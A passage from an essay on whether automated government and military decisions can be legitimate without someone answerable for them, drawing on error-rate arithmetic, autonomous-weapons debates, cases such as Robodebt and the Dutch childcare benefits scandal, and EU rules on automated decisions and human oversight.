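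Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so rates of 4 per cent and 1 per cent would give the same answer. For the hardest cases in Microsoft's study, the rates were 64 per cent for the physicians with reference materials and 17 per cent for the tool, which gives 73 per cent.

Appeals would have to work very well to correct 75 per cent of errors, because *r* is a share of all errors, not just those that reach a tribunal. If a tribunal corrected nine out of ten of the mistakes brought to it, five out of six of the people wronged would have to appeal for the total to reach 75 per cent. Many people are too ill to appeal or do not realise that the decision was wrong. A claimant who gets money by mistake has no reason to appeal. If half the errors were of that kind, claimants' appeals could never correct more than half of all errors.

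The department could also let people appeal against the machine. If those appeals correct a share *s* of its errors, the formula becomes

*r* = 1 − (*m*/*h*) × (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 50 per cent, the machine leaves 50 errors, and appeals would have to correct 87.5 per cent of the officials' errors to match that.

| System | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Share corrected on appeal | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
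| Officials, no appeals | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Officials, with appeals | 400 | 75 per cent | 100 |
| Machine, no appeals | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Machine, with appeals | 100 | 50 per cent | 50 |
| Simpler machine, with appeals | 150 | 50 per cent | 75 |

Given these figures, anyone who defends human decision-makers on the ground that appeals catch their mistakes has to show that those appeals work far better than appeals against a machine would. But a critic who cares only about accuracy should also want appeals against the machine, since they halve its errors. Accuracy and answerability conflict only if a program has to be less accurate to be answerable, for instance because nobody can explain what the best program does and the department has to use a simpler one. Even then, a simpler program with appeals can make fewer errors than a better one without them, as the last row shows.

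The example also assumes that somebody knows the error rates. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar compares such systems with medicine. He thinks patients may reasonably rely on a tool that no one can explain, because researchers can check its accuracy in trials and because patients trust their doctors, who want the same thing as they do. He argues that these features are often missing when people use computer systems to exercise power over others. Denise's interests differ from the department's, because the department saves money when she loses. There is also no equivalent of a laboratory test for whether she qualified, since that depends on whether she can do things like cook safely, repeatedly and to an acceptable standard, and people who know all the facts can disagree about that. Somebody has to settle the disputed cases before anyone can say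 that the program is 90 per cent accurate, and Denise has an interest in who that is. However, an expert panel could do this on a random sample without hearing from her, and its estimate would probably be better than one based on appeals, because the people who appeal are not typical.

### When no appeal can undo the error

The 75 per cent figure counts a corrected error as if it had never happened. This is roughly right if the department pays Denise her arrears after a month. It is less right if she has had to give back an adapted car that she leased with the benefit, or has fallen behind with her rent. Suppose a corrected error still does a fraction *d* of the harm that an uncorrected one does. Officials whose decisions are open to appeal then match the unanswerable machine only when

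*r* = (1 − *m*/*h*) / (1 − *d*)

If *d* is a fifth, appeals must correct about 94 per cent of the officials' errors. If *d* is more than a quarter, even an appeal system that corrected every error would leave too much harm to close the gap.

Wrongly killing someone is the extreme case, since *d* is 1 and a later ruling does nothing for the dead. If soldiers kill the wrong person 400 times and machines 100 times, those are the final numbers, whatever courts or inquiries say afterwards. Inquiries could still make soldiers more careful in future, but they would have to bring the soldiers' error rate down from 40 per cent to 10 to make up the difference. (Courts that impose the death penalty can hear the appeal before the execution, so there *r* can be high. Nobody can do that in a firefight.)

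So the argument from results is strongest in war, the case for which philosophers developed the opposing argument. In benefits offices, a defender of answerability can say that appeals prevent much of the harm. In war, the defender has to say that having someone answer for a death matters even if more people die as a result. Heyns says something like this when he calls accountability an essential part of the right to life and asks what happens to the people in the machine's 10 per cent if nobody answers for them. But people in the soldiers' 40 per cent might reply that living matters more to them than having someone answer for their deaths.

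In war, accuracy and answerability are still linked in one practical way, because nobody can know that a weapon makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time without finding out whom it killed. An army that does not investigate deaths has no grounds for claiming that its machines are more accurate than its soldiers.

### Letting the machine advise

Asaro proposes that accurate machines only advise soldiers, so that nobody would have to choose between careless soldiers and accurate machines. Like Heyns, he separates whether a machine could perform well enough from whether it ought to decide, so for him no measure of performance could settle the second question. He also thinks that armies can avoid many of the failings on Arkin's list without automating any decisions. For example, a pilot who flies a drone from a distant base is in no danger and so has less reason to panic. Arkin answers that people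 have abused drones too, even with a human operator in charge, and that distance can numb the operator to the humanity of the people on the screen.

But advice helps only when people follow it. Suppose an officer follows the machine in 800 cases out of 1,000 and overrules it in 200, and that the officer is no better than usual in those 200. Each group then contains 80 errors, for a total of 160. That is far fewer than 400, but 60 more people die than if the officer had always followed the machine. The right to overrule helps only if the officer can tell when the machine is likely to be wrong. Sometimes that is plausible. Sparrow gives the example of a badly wounded soldier, cut off from his comrades, whom a computer could easily mistake for one lying in ambush.

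Raz's theory raises another problem for Asaro. If an officer would obey the laws of war better by simply doing what the machine recommends, the officer has reason, on Raz's account, to treat the recommendation as settling the matter, much as the yacht club's members treat the board's rule. An adviser the officer always ought to follow is hard to distinguish from an authority. Asaro can avoid this conclusion only by holding that a human decision is worth some additional errors. He seems to accept that, since he would require human review even of a machine that measurably outperforms people.

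An army that wants autonomous weapons for their speed, or because enemies may cut its communications, will not be satisfied with a program that only advises. In Denise's case, an official has time to read the program's recommendation, call her and decide the next day, so Asaro's reply works much better for benefits than for air combat.

### The standard owed to civilians

Sparrow objects to Arkin's choice of standard. Suppose a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters. Sparrow says it is no excuse that other soldiers in similar circumstances kill three. Soldiers can always refrain from attacking civilians deliberately or negligently, so it is reasonable to expect perfect compliance, even though they seldom achieve it. It is therefore wrong to send a machine that one knows will sometimes break the rules, unless the number of civilian deaths is all that matters,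 a controversial assumption that Sparrow thinks Arkin needs.

Sparrow is right about the soldier's excuse, but the general who decides whom or what to send is in a different position. She can demand perfect conduct from a battalion, but after reading the Surgeon General's survey she cannot predict it. If she may not send a machine because she knows it will sometimes kill civilians unlawfully, it is hard to see why she may send a battalion when she knows the same about it. One possible reason is that the soldiers will be to blame for what they do, while the machine will not. But that repeats the responsibility gap argument and gives people who doubt it no new reason to accept it.

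Some defenders of autonomous weapons appeal to what civilians would choose. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes on militants to the Pakistani army's far more destructive ground operations. Civilians elsewhere might likewise prefer autonomous weapons to heavily armed nineteen-year-old soldiers. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the attacker has in effect told the villagers to accept the machines or face the soldiers. This seems correct, so the villagers' preference gives nobody permission to attack them. But it is still good evidence about which attack they have more reason to fear. If the answerability condition exists for their sake, anyone who insists on it when they would gladly trade it for safety owes them an explanation.

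### Juries that give no reasons

Those who argue that people already accept unanswerable decision-makers usually start with juries. An English jury can send a defendant to prison for life without giving reasons, and jurors who reveal their deliberations commit a crime. Under the strict reading of the answerability condition, every jury conviction is illegitimate, which is a good reason to doubt that reading.

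In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether a trial can be fair when the jurors give no reasons for their verdict. A jury in Liège had convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering the politician André Cools after answering yes to four short questions about him, and he was sentenced to twenty years. The Court held that the right to a fair trial does not require jurors to give reasons, but that the defendant and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Clear directions from the judge, precise questions to the jury and a proper appeal can achieve this. The Court found Taxquet's trial unfair because the questions were so vague that he could not tell which evidence had convinced the jurors, and no higher court could reconsider the facts.

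So the judges did not treat juries as an exception to answerability. A jury system meets the condition if the institution around the jurors can explain and correct what they do, and Belgium's was defective because it could not. But in 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn, and the trial court fined the jurors and jailed those who would not pay. A higher court freed them, and English jurors have been safe from punishment for their verdicts ever since. That immunity protected the defendant, because a jury that had to answer to the king's judges would have convicted him. Answering to the wrong people can be worse than answering to nobody, so defenders of answerability need to say who should be able to demand it.

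### The judge who could not be sued

Judges give reasons, but in most countries the people they wrong cannot sue them. In 1971 the mother of Linda Spitler, a fifteen-year-old girl in Indiana, asked Judge Harold Stump to approve her daughter's sterilisation. He did so the same day, without a hearing or anyone to speak for Linda. Doctors operated within a week and told her they were removing her appendix. She found out the truth only after she had married and could not conceive. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that Stump was immune from her lawsuit, because approving the petition was a judicial act and he had not clearly lacked all jurisdiction.

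The usual defence of immunity is that judges who feared lawsuits from every losing party would decide timidly. This defence is compatible with the answerability condition as long as a higher court can reverse the judge, since immunity removes only one of the possible consequences. In his dissent, Justice Lewis Powell pointed out that the defence assumes people have some other way to vindicate their rights, and that Stump had deprived Linda Spitler of every one. She could not appeal against an order she had never heard of, and by the time she learned of it no court could have undone the operation. It is much more natural to conclude from the case that Stump's order was illegitimate, and that the law should have given her a remedy, than that unanswerable decisions can be legitimate.

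Final courts are more of a problem. If anyone who makes a serious decision must answer to a forum, then the forum must answer for its own ruling, which is also a serious decision, and so on without end. Defenders of the condition can allow the chain to be circular. Supreme court judges publish their reasons, legislators can change the law those judges interpreted, and voters can replace the legislators. None of this helps a prisoner who has just lost a last appeal. So to be plausible, the condition must require only that people can get an answer at some stage, not that every ruling be open to further challenge.

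### Voters behind a curtain

Voters in a secret ballot give no reasons and face no consequences, and nobody can find out how they voted. John Stuart Mill objected to this in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that a vote is a trust which a citizen holds for the public, so citizens should normally cast it where the public can see and criticise them. Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872 anyway, because landlords and employers were using open voting to punish tenants and workers. As with Penn's jury, secrecy protected people from having to answer to somebody more powerful.

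Ordinary elections do not refute the answerability condition, because voters only choose a government. The people they elect make the decisions about individuals and can be questioned about those decisions. Voting is harder to reconcile with the condition when voters themselves decide about individuals, as they did in some Swiss towns that put citizenship applications to a ballot. In 2000 the voters of Emmen, near Lucerne, accepted only the Italian applicants and rejected the rest, most of whom were from the former Yugoslavia.

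In 2003 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court found Emmen's rejections discriminatory. In a companion case from Zürich, it held that deciding citizenship by secret ballot was unconstitutional because rejected applicants are entitled to reasons, which voters in a secret ballot cannot give. The court thus struck down a democratic practice because nobody could answer for the result. Critics complained that the judges had overridden the people, but in 2008 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to bring the ballots back.

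### Drawing lots

Nobody can answer for the result of a lottery, because there is no reason why one person wins and another loses. In 2008 Oregon had enough money to give public health insurance to about 10,000 more adults. Nearly 90,000 people signed up, and officials drew lots. Most people would not call this illegitimate, though they would object if a court decided a lawsuit by tossing a coin, because the parties to a lawsuit have unequal claims and the judge's job is to assess them. Where claims are equal, or nobody can rank them reliably, drawing lots treats people fairly because nothing about them affects the result.

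Lotteries therefore seem to defeat the strict reading of both conditions, since a random draw cannot answer for anything or understand what health insurance means to a sick person. A defender of the strict reading can say that the officials who chose to hold a lottery are the real deciders, and that the draw is only their tool. But by the same reasoning, the civil servants who chose Denise's program may be the real deciders too. The defender needs some difference between a lottery and a program, and the most promising one is that the officials in Oregon could say in advance how the draw would treat everybody, because each name had the same chance. A program that has learned from past cases may sort people by features that no official chose or knows about.

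On the institutional reading, a lottery can easily be legitimate, as long as somebody can justify holding it and show that it was fair. In December 1969 American officials drew birthdays from a container to decide the order in which to draft young men for Vietnam. They had put the capsules in month by month and had not mixed them well, so men born late in the year tended to be called up first. Statisticians complained, and the government changed its method the following year. There was no reason why the draw picked any particular man, so the men could not have asked for one, but they could get an answer about whether the capsules had been properly mixed. Someone who loses a benefit because a program ranked her below other claimants can also ask for the reason behind her ranking, because there was one.

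## Does the argument apply to automated government decisions?

Some steps in the argument against autonomous weapons are weaker in Denise's case, and others are stronger. She is alive and can complain, she lives under the government that stopped her payment, and she knows which department to write to. The widow of a man killed in an airstrike can seldom make the army explain why it killed him.

### Weapons and benefits compared

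The strict reading is less attractive for benefits than for weapons, because an appeal can undo much of the harm of a stopped payment but none of the harm of a killing. Few people would insist on questioning whoever weighed their case if a tribunal could restore the money in a month.

A claimant can also sue the department. Sparrow worried that prosecutors would have nobody they could fairly punish for what an autonomous weapon did. But a claimant who wants her money back needs only a defendant who can pay, not a guilty official, and the state can pay whether a clerk or a program handled her file. So the responsibility gap does little to support the argument here, at least in countries where people can take the state to court.

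The number of people affected makes the argument stronger. An officer who launches one weapon endangers the people in one area, while a faulty rule in a benefits program can reach hundreds of thousands of people before a tribunal hears the first appeal. Officials also make mistakes, but their mistakes vary and a colleague may notice them, whereas a program repeats the same mistake in every similar file. That repetition could help the people affected, because one ruling could correct every case if the department applies it to everyone.

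Denise's case also differs from the soldier's in that the department acts in her name as a citizen and claims that its decision binds her. An army does not act on behalf of enemy soldiers or claim that they ought to accept its decision to shoot them. Waldron's argument about agents and Darwall's about demands therefore fit Denise's case better.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to claim back welfare payments under a scheme known as Robodebt. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported on it in July 2023. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), software compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income each person had declared to the department. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and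 explain. If the person did not reply, or just confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the entire financial year.

The law, however, set benefits by what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first thirteen fortnights of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other thirteen, correctly declaring that she had earned nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The software would spread this evenly over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, and count $13,000 of undeclared income while she was on benefits. The method gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year, but people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have one.

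Before Robodebt, staff had used such mismatches only to pick about 20,000 files a year for review, and had then contacted the person or the employer. By late 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 notices a week. It expected people to prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Online replies saved the department money, so staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

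In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) writes that the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded the money, but refunds could not undo all the harm. The judge refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a debt.

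### Why it lasted four years

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. By January 2017 the press had published many stories about wrong debts. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a benefits worker's warning that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied. When the minister, Alan Tudge, learned that the worker had spoken to a journalist, he took less than fifteen minutes to dictate a response, which did not address the incorrect debts.

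Australia had the institutions that the institutional reading requires, and people used them. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017. Social Services sent the office a new in-house legal opinion in favour of averaging. When the office pressed for the earlier advice, officials dismissed that advice by giving a false account of how the scheme had changed. The Ombudsman accepted in the final report that the scheme was lawful, and ministers then cited the report against their critics.

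Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but nobody acted on it. When a woman called Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it to zero, hoping that this would end the case. A second lawsuit, *Amato*, resulted in a court declaration against averaging in November 2019.

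All three of Bovens's stages existed on paper. But an ombudsman who receives false information cannot judge what happened, and a tribunal whose rulings help only the person who appealed cannot stop a mistake that affects 433,000 people. So the institutional reading requires more than the existence of a forum. The agency must also tell the forum the truth and apply its findings to everyone in the same position.

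### Who answered for Robodebt

The Australian state eventually answered for Robodebt, mostly with money. In June 2026 Beach approved a settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation, on top of $112 million from an earlier settlement. It covers, for the first time, people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments of $1,750 or $1,000 should go out by March 2027, and payments to people who asked for individual assessment should start in mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the online system opened.

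Beach's reasons also show how much easier it is to hold a state responsible than an official. The claimants alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that particular officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to that. This would have been hard to establish. Attributing the officials' conduct to the Commonwealth would, the judge thought, have been "smooth sailing". (Because the case settled, no court decided whether any official had committed the wrong.)

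Few individuals suffered serious consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them, but only the four still in the public service received sanctions, ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of the six people whom the royal commission had referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 as they prepared the proposal for cabinet, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either to prosecutors, partly because key admissions from the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial. An inquiry may thus be able to get people to explain themselves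 only if a court cannot use what they say to punish them.

Scott Morrison, who took the scheme to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, was not one of the two. The royal commission had found that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the anti-corruption commission attributed his failure to spot the misleading advice to the departments. The AAP news agency quotes a former minister as saying he had "relied upon, and followed" the advice he got. The institutional reading often depends on ministerial responsibility, which gives the public little if a minister can answer that he followed advice.

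The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also asked for a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and access to the rules for independent experts. In July 2026, the government was still promising to develop one, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that September, but her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) acknowledges the government is unlikely to support it.

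### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the office stopped their payments and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of very small mistakes.

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes several policies that made this possible. Under "all or nothing", parents could lose the whole allowance because of an error in part of a claim. Under the "80-20" approach, officials acted against parents in groups, accepting the risk of pursuing law-abiding ones. Parents whom officials judged to have shown malice or gross negligence could not pay in instalments. The legislation had no hardship clause to soften these policies.

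DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that the tax office ordered a woman named Gerda and her husband to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. They fell behind, their debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though the other DutchNews article says over 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home without the scandal. By January 2024, 722 families had asked for help over the removals, and in 23 cases the children were back home.

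Software played a smaller part in these decisions than in Robodebt. It helped to choose whom to investigate, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in making that choice. But officials and judges applied the repayment rules. The 2020 report found that the administrative courts enforced those rules ruthlessly for years, beyond what the law prescribed, until the Council of State, the highest of those courts, changed course in October 2019.

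Civil servants had warned as early as 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office over its treatment of several hundred families, but the government treated that affair as an isolated case. Several ministries shared responsibility, parliament repeatedly received incomplete or late information, and the parents got hardly any. The committee concluded that no leading politician or official had taken responsibility for the affair. This is an example of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, and it did not depend on automation.

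In January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned. This was a consequence in Bovens's sense, but a mild one, because an election was due two months later and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, kept his job afterwards. In the debate on the resignation, one MP argued that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem (Tweede Kamer, *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021).

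A second, broader inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), agreed. It found that cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts had all failed, and had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment by using data to look for fraud. It warned that the same thing could happen again tomorrow and recommended giving people a right to personal contact with the government. In a debate a year later, an opposition MP repeated the warning and complained that reports had disappeared into a drawer, according to a record on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate.

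### Was the software to blame?

The Robodebt software was simple enough to explain. It divided one number by another, and lawyers saw what was wrong with this before the scheme started. In 2015 the department also ran a version in which staff handled the cases by hand, and they too raised debts based on the tax data when people did not reply. The Dutch scandal involved even less technology. This evidence suggests the fault lay mainly with officials who refused to answer, and with politicians who rewarded them for savings.

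But automation made refusing much cheaper. When staff had to contact people before raising a debt, a claimant could tell someone that she had lost her job in December, and the department could process only as many cases as its staff could handle. Most of the planned savings depended on removing those conversations. The online system worked so badly that the department later hired large numbers of temporary workers, but the scheme continued. Hiring them did not restore the safeguard, because they had no power to change the result.

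A good program and an answerable department protect people in different ways, and Robodebt had neither. If the department had used the same software but listened to its lawyers and the tribunal, it would have dropped averaging by early 2017 at the latest, and many people would never have received a letter. If it had used a lawful method based on real fortnightly earnings but still refused to answer anyone, far fewer people would have lost money, but those whose records were wrong would have been just as helpless.

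The answerability condition makes sense only if people can get an answer soon enough for it to help them. A critic might say that Robodebt met the condition because there have been hearings, refunds and a settlement. That is true if an answer at any date is enough, but it would also mean that someone who received a false debt notice in 2016 was subject to a legitimate decision because a judge would later call the scheme a fiasco.

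### What governments have to explain

Robodebt would have been easy to explain. Programs that learn from past cases may be harder to explain, because even the people who run them sometimes cannot say why they reached a particular decision. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes this opacity from the kind created when companies keep their software secret. Robodebt is an example of a third, simpler kind, in which an agency could explain its decisions but chooses not to.

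In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher objects to government by algorithms that people cannot follow, though he grants that it might produce better results. He argues that legitimate public decision-making has to leave room for people to take part and to understand what is going on, and that relying on such systems reduces both. He draws on an argument against rule by experts, which holds that superior knowledge does not by itself entitle experts to rule. Danaher considers resisting these systems and finding ways to live with them, and he doubts that either will work.

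Danaher's requirement of participation suits making laws better than deciding claims. Denise never had a say in her own award beyond supplying evidence, and few claimants understood benefits law even before automation. His argument is more convincing if it concerns what the public as a whole can understand, including the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who found out what was wrong with Robodebt.

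Lazar starts from there in his account of democratic duties of explanation. He argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can work out that those who hold it are using it properly. So the powerful must be able to explain their decisions and the software they use. Because this duty falls on the people in charge, Lazar's argument also supports the institutional reading. By his standard, the Australian ministers who insisted that the system had not changed acted wrongly, since they deprived the public of what it needed to judge them. But because the explanation is meant for the community, a department might meet Lazar's requirement by publishing its rules and test results and still leave Denise unsure why it had stopped her payment.

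Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) covers that gap. She argues that people need explanations for what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot simply leave. They need to know the rules before a decision so that they can plan, and they need to know afterwards how the rules led to the result so that they can spot mistakes and hold someone to account. The woman with $26,000 of income could have seen the error at a glance if her notice had shown the division.

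Explaining decisions can help people cheat. If a tax office published everything that makes a claim look suspicious, fraudsters would avoid those things. This may justify some secrecy about how the office selects people to investigate, although the Dutch tax office used nationality in that selection. It does not justify refusing to tell people why they owe money, because knowing how the office calculated their debt would do little to help them cheat.

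In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2024), Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari start from a theory that official decisions are democratically legitimate only if they serve the elected lawmaker's purposes, rest on reasons that fit those purposes, and do so in a way the public can examine. They argue that machine learning does not meet this standard because a statistical pattern in old cases is not the right kind of reason. For example, a program might learn that applicants from a certain postcode usually lose their claims, but no parliament made postcode a ground for refusing support.

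They judge a government's use of machine learning by how far it replaces decisions that people could previously examine, and by whether the institutions around it still give reasons. They do not conclude that governments should never use it. Their standard also applies to simpler software. Parliament wanted to support Australians in the fortnights when they had little or no money, but averaging their income treated people as if those fortnights had not existed.

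If an agency cannot explain each result, Abiri would let it publish stable principles for the system, send people short letters with reasons, and offer a predictable way to challenge a decision. These suggestions are sensible, but Abiri's account concerns perceived legitimacy, so a letter that persuaded people without giving the real grounds might satisfy it. Such a letter would not satisfy Vredenburgh's account, because people cannot correct a mistake that the letter conceals.

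### Officials are opaque too

A critic can reply that nobody can observe an official's reasoning either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. An official who turns down a claim may be equally mistaken about why. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argue that people often demand more transparency from machines than from one another.

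The best answer is to separate what caused a decision from what justifies it. Denise needs to know which rule the official applied and what evidence he relied on, and she needs a tribunal that will reverse the decision if the rule or the evidence does not support it. She does not need an account of his neurons, or even of his motives. If his stated reasons are good, it matters less that he was tired or irritable when he found them, but it still matters if he would have found different ones for someone of another race.

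This answer also helps the critic, because a program can supply reasons of that sort. If the program lists the rule and the evidence, and the department must pay Denise when they turn out not to support the result, she has what she would need from an official. So a program's opacity does not make a government decision illegitimate, as long as the department commits itself to reasons that support the result on their own. The argument does rule out cases where the department defends a result by citing the program's record of accuracy, or cannot give a reason at all.

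One advantage people still have as sources of explanation is that others can question them and compare their accounts. The royal commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and discovered the deception partly because their stories did not match the documents. Yao worries that organisations that delegate work to AI may gradually lose the people who can give such answers, even as the work improves. If the staff who understood the benefit rules have retired and software handles every claim, a future inquiry may find nobody useful to question.

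One advantage of programs is that an auditor can take ten thousand applications, change only the applicant's nationality, run the program again and count how many results differ. Nobody can do that with an official, who will remember the first file or guess the purpose of the second. The test would suit a system like the one the Dutch tax office used to select parents. But an auditor can run it only with the agency's cooperation or a power to compel it. In Australia, Social Services sent the Ombudsman the favourable legal opinion and withheld the unfavourable one until the Ombudsman's office pressed for it.

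## Does human review make an automated decision answerable?

An auditor who alters ten thousand applications can show that a program treats nationalities differently, but that won't explain why Denise's payment stopped. Lawmakers have mostly tried to get people like her an answer through human review, in which a person checks an automated decision before it takes effect or after someone complains. Review gives Denise someone to question, and might satisfy even the strict reading, but only if the reviewer really decides the case rather than signing whatever the program produces.

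### Europe's rule on decisions by software alone

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents, but it must then let the person reach a human being, put their case and contest the result. EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions, and a benefits agency would normally rely on such a law to justify them. The claimant's safeguards are then whatever that law contains.

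Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would protect hardly anyone if one click by an official took a decision outside it. The 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities therefore count human review only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied much the same idea to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app after software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but the court held that their part was little more than symbolic.

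The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a different evasion in *SCHUFA*, also in 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It would not give the details, which it considered a trade secret, and said the bank had made the decision. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, so it could not explain it to her either. The judges noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, and ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By this reasoning, Article 22 still applies when an official nearly always does what a program recommends.

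In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) the same court set out what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's software rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a firm claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Such an explanation would have let the Australian woman with $26,000 of income see how averaging had affected her.

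Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed moving away from its general ban as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the plan but, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a compromise text among the member states that appeared to keep the article's structure. The member states agreed on a common position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The original wording applies until those negotiations finish.

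### The AI Act's overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates systems more than decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so it would probably cover Denise's program if she lived in France. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of such systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Another article requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

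When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if this requirement is disproportionate under their law, governments may drop it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

Article 14 does not let Denise speak to the overseer, who answers to an employer. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out her own right. If an agency bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and she thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has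 published an argument that it may have little practical effect alongside the GDPR.

These duties have different start dates. The oversight rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives one reason, which is that the standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that makers are supposed to follow. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless they change them significantly before then. The right to an explanation is outside the postponed chapters, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so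 an agency could argue that the right applies to nothing until December 2027.

### Britain allows more

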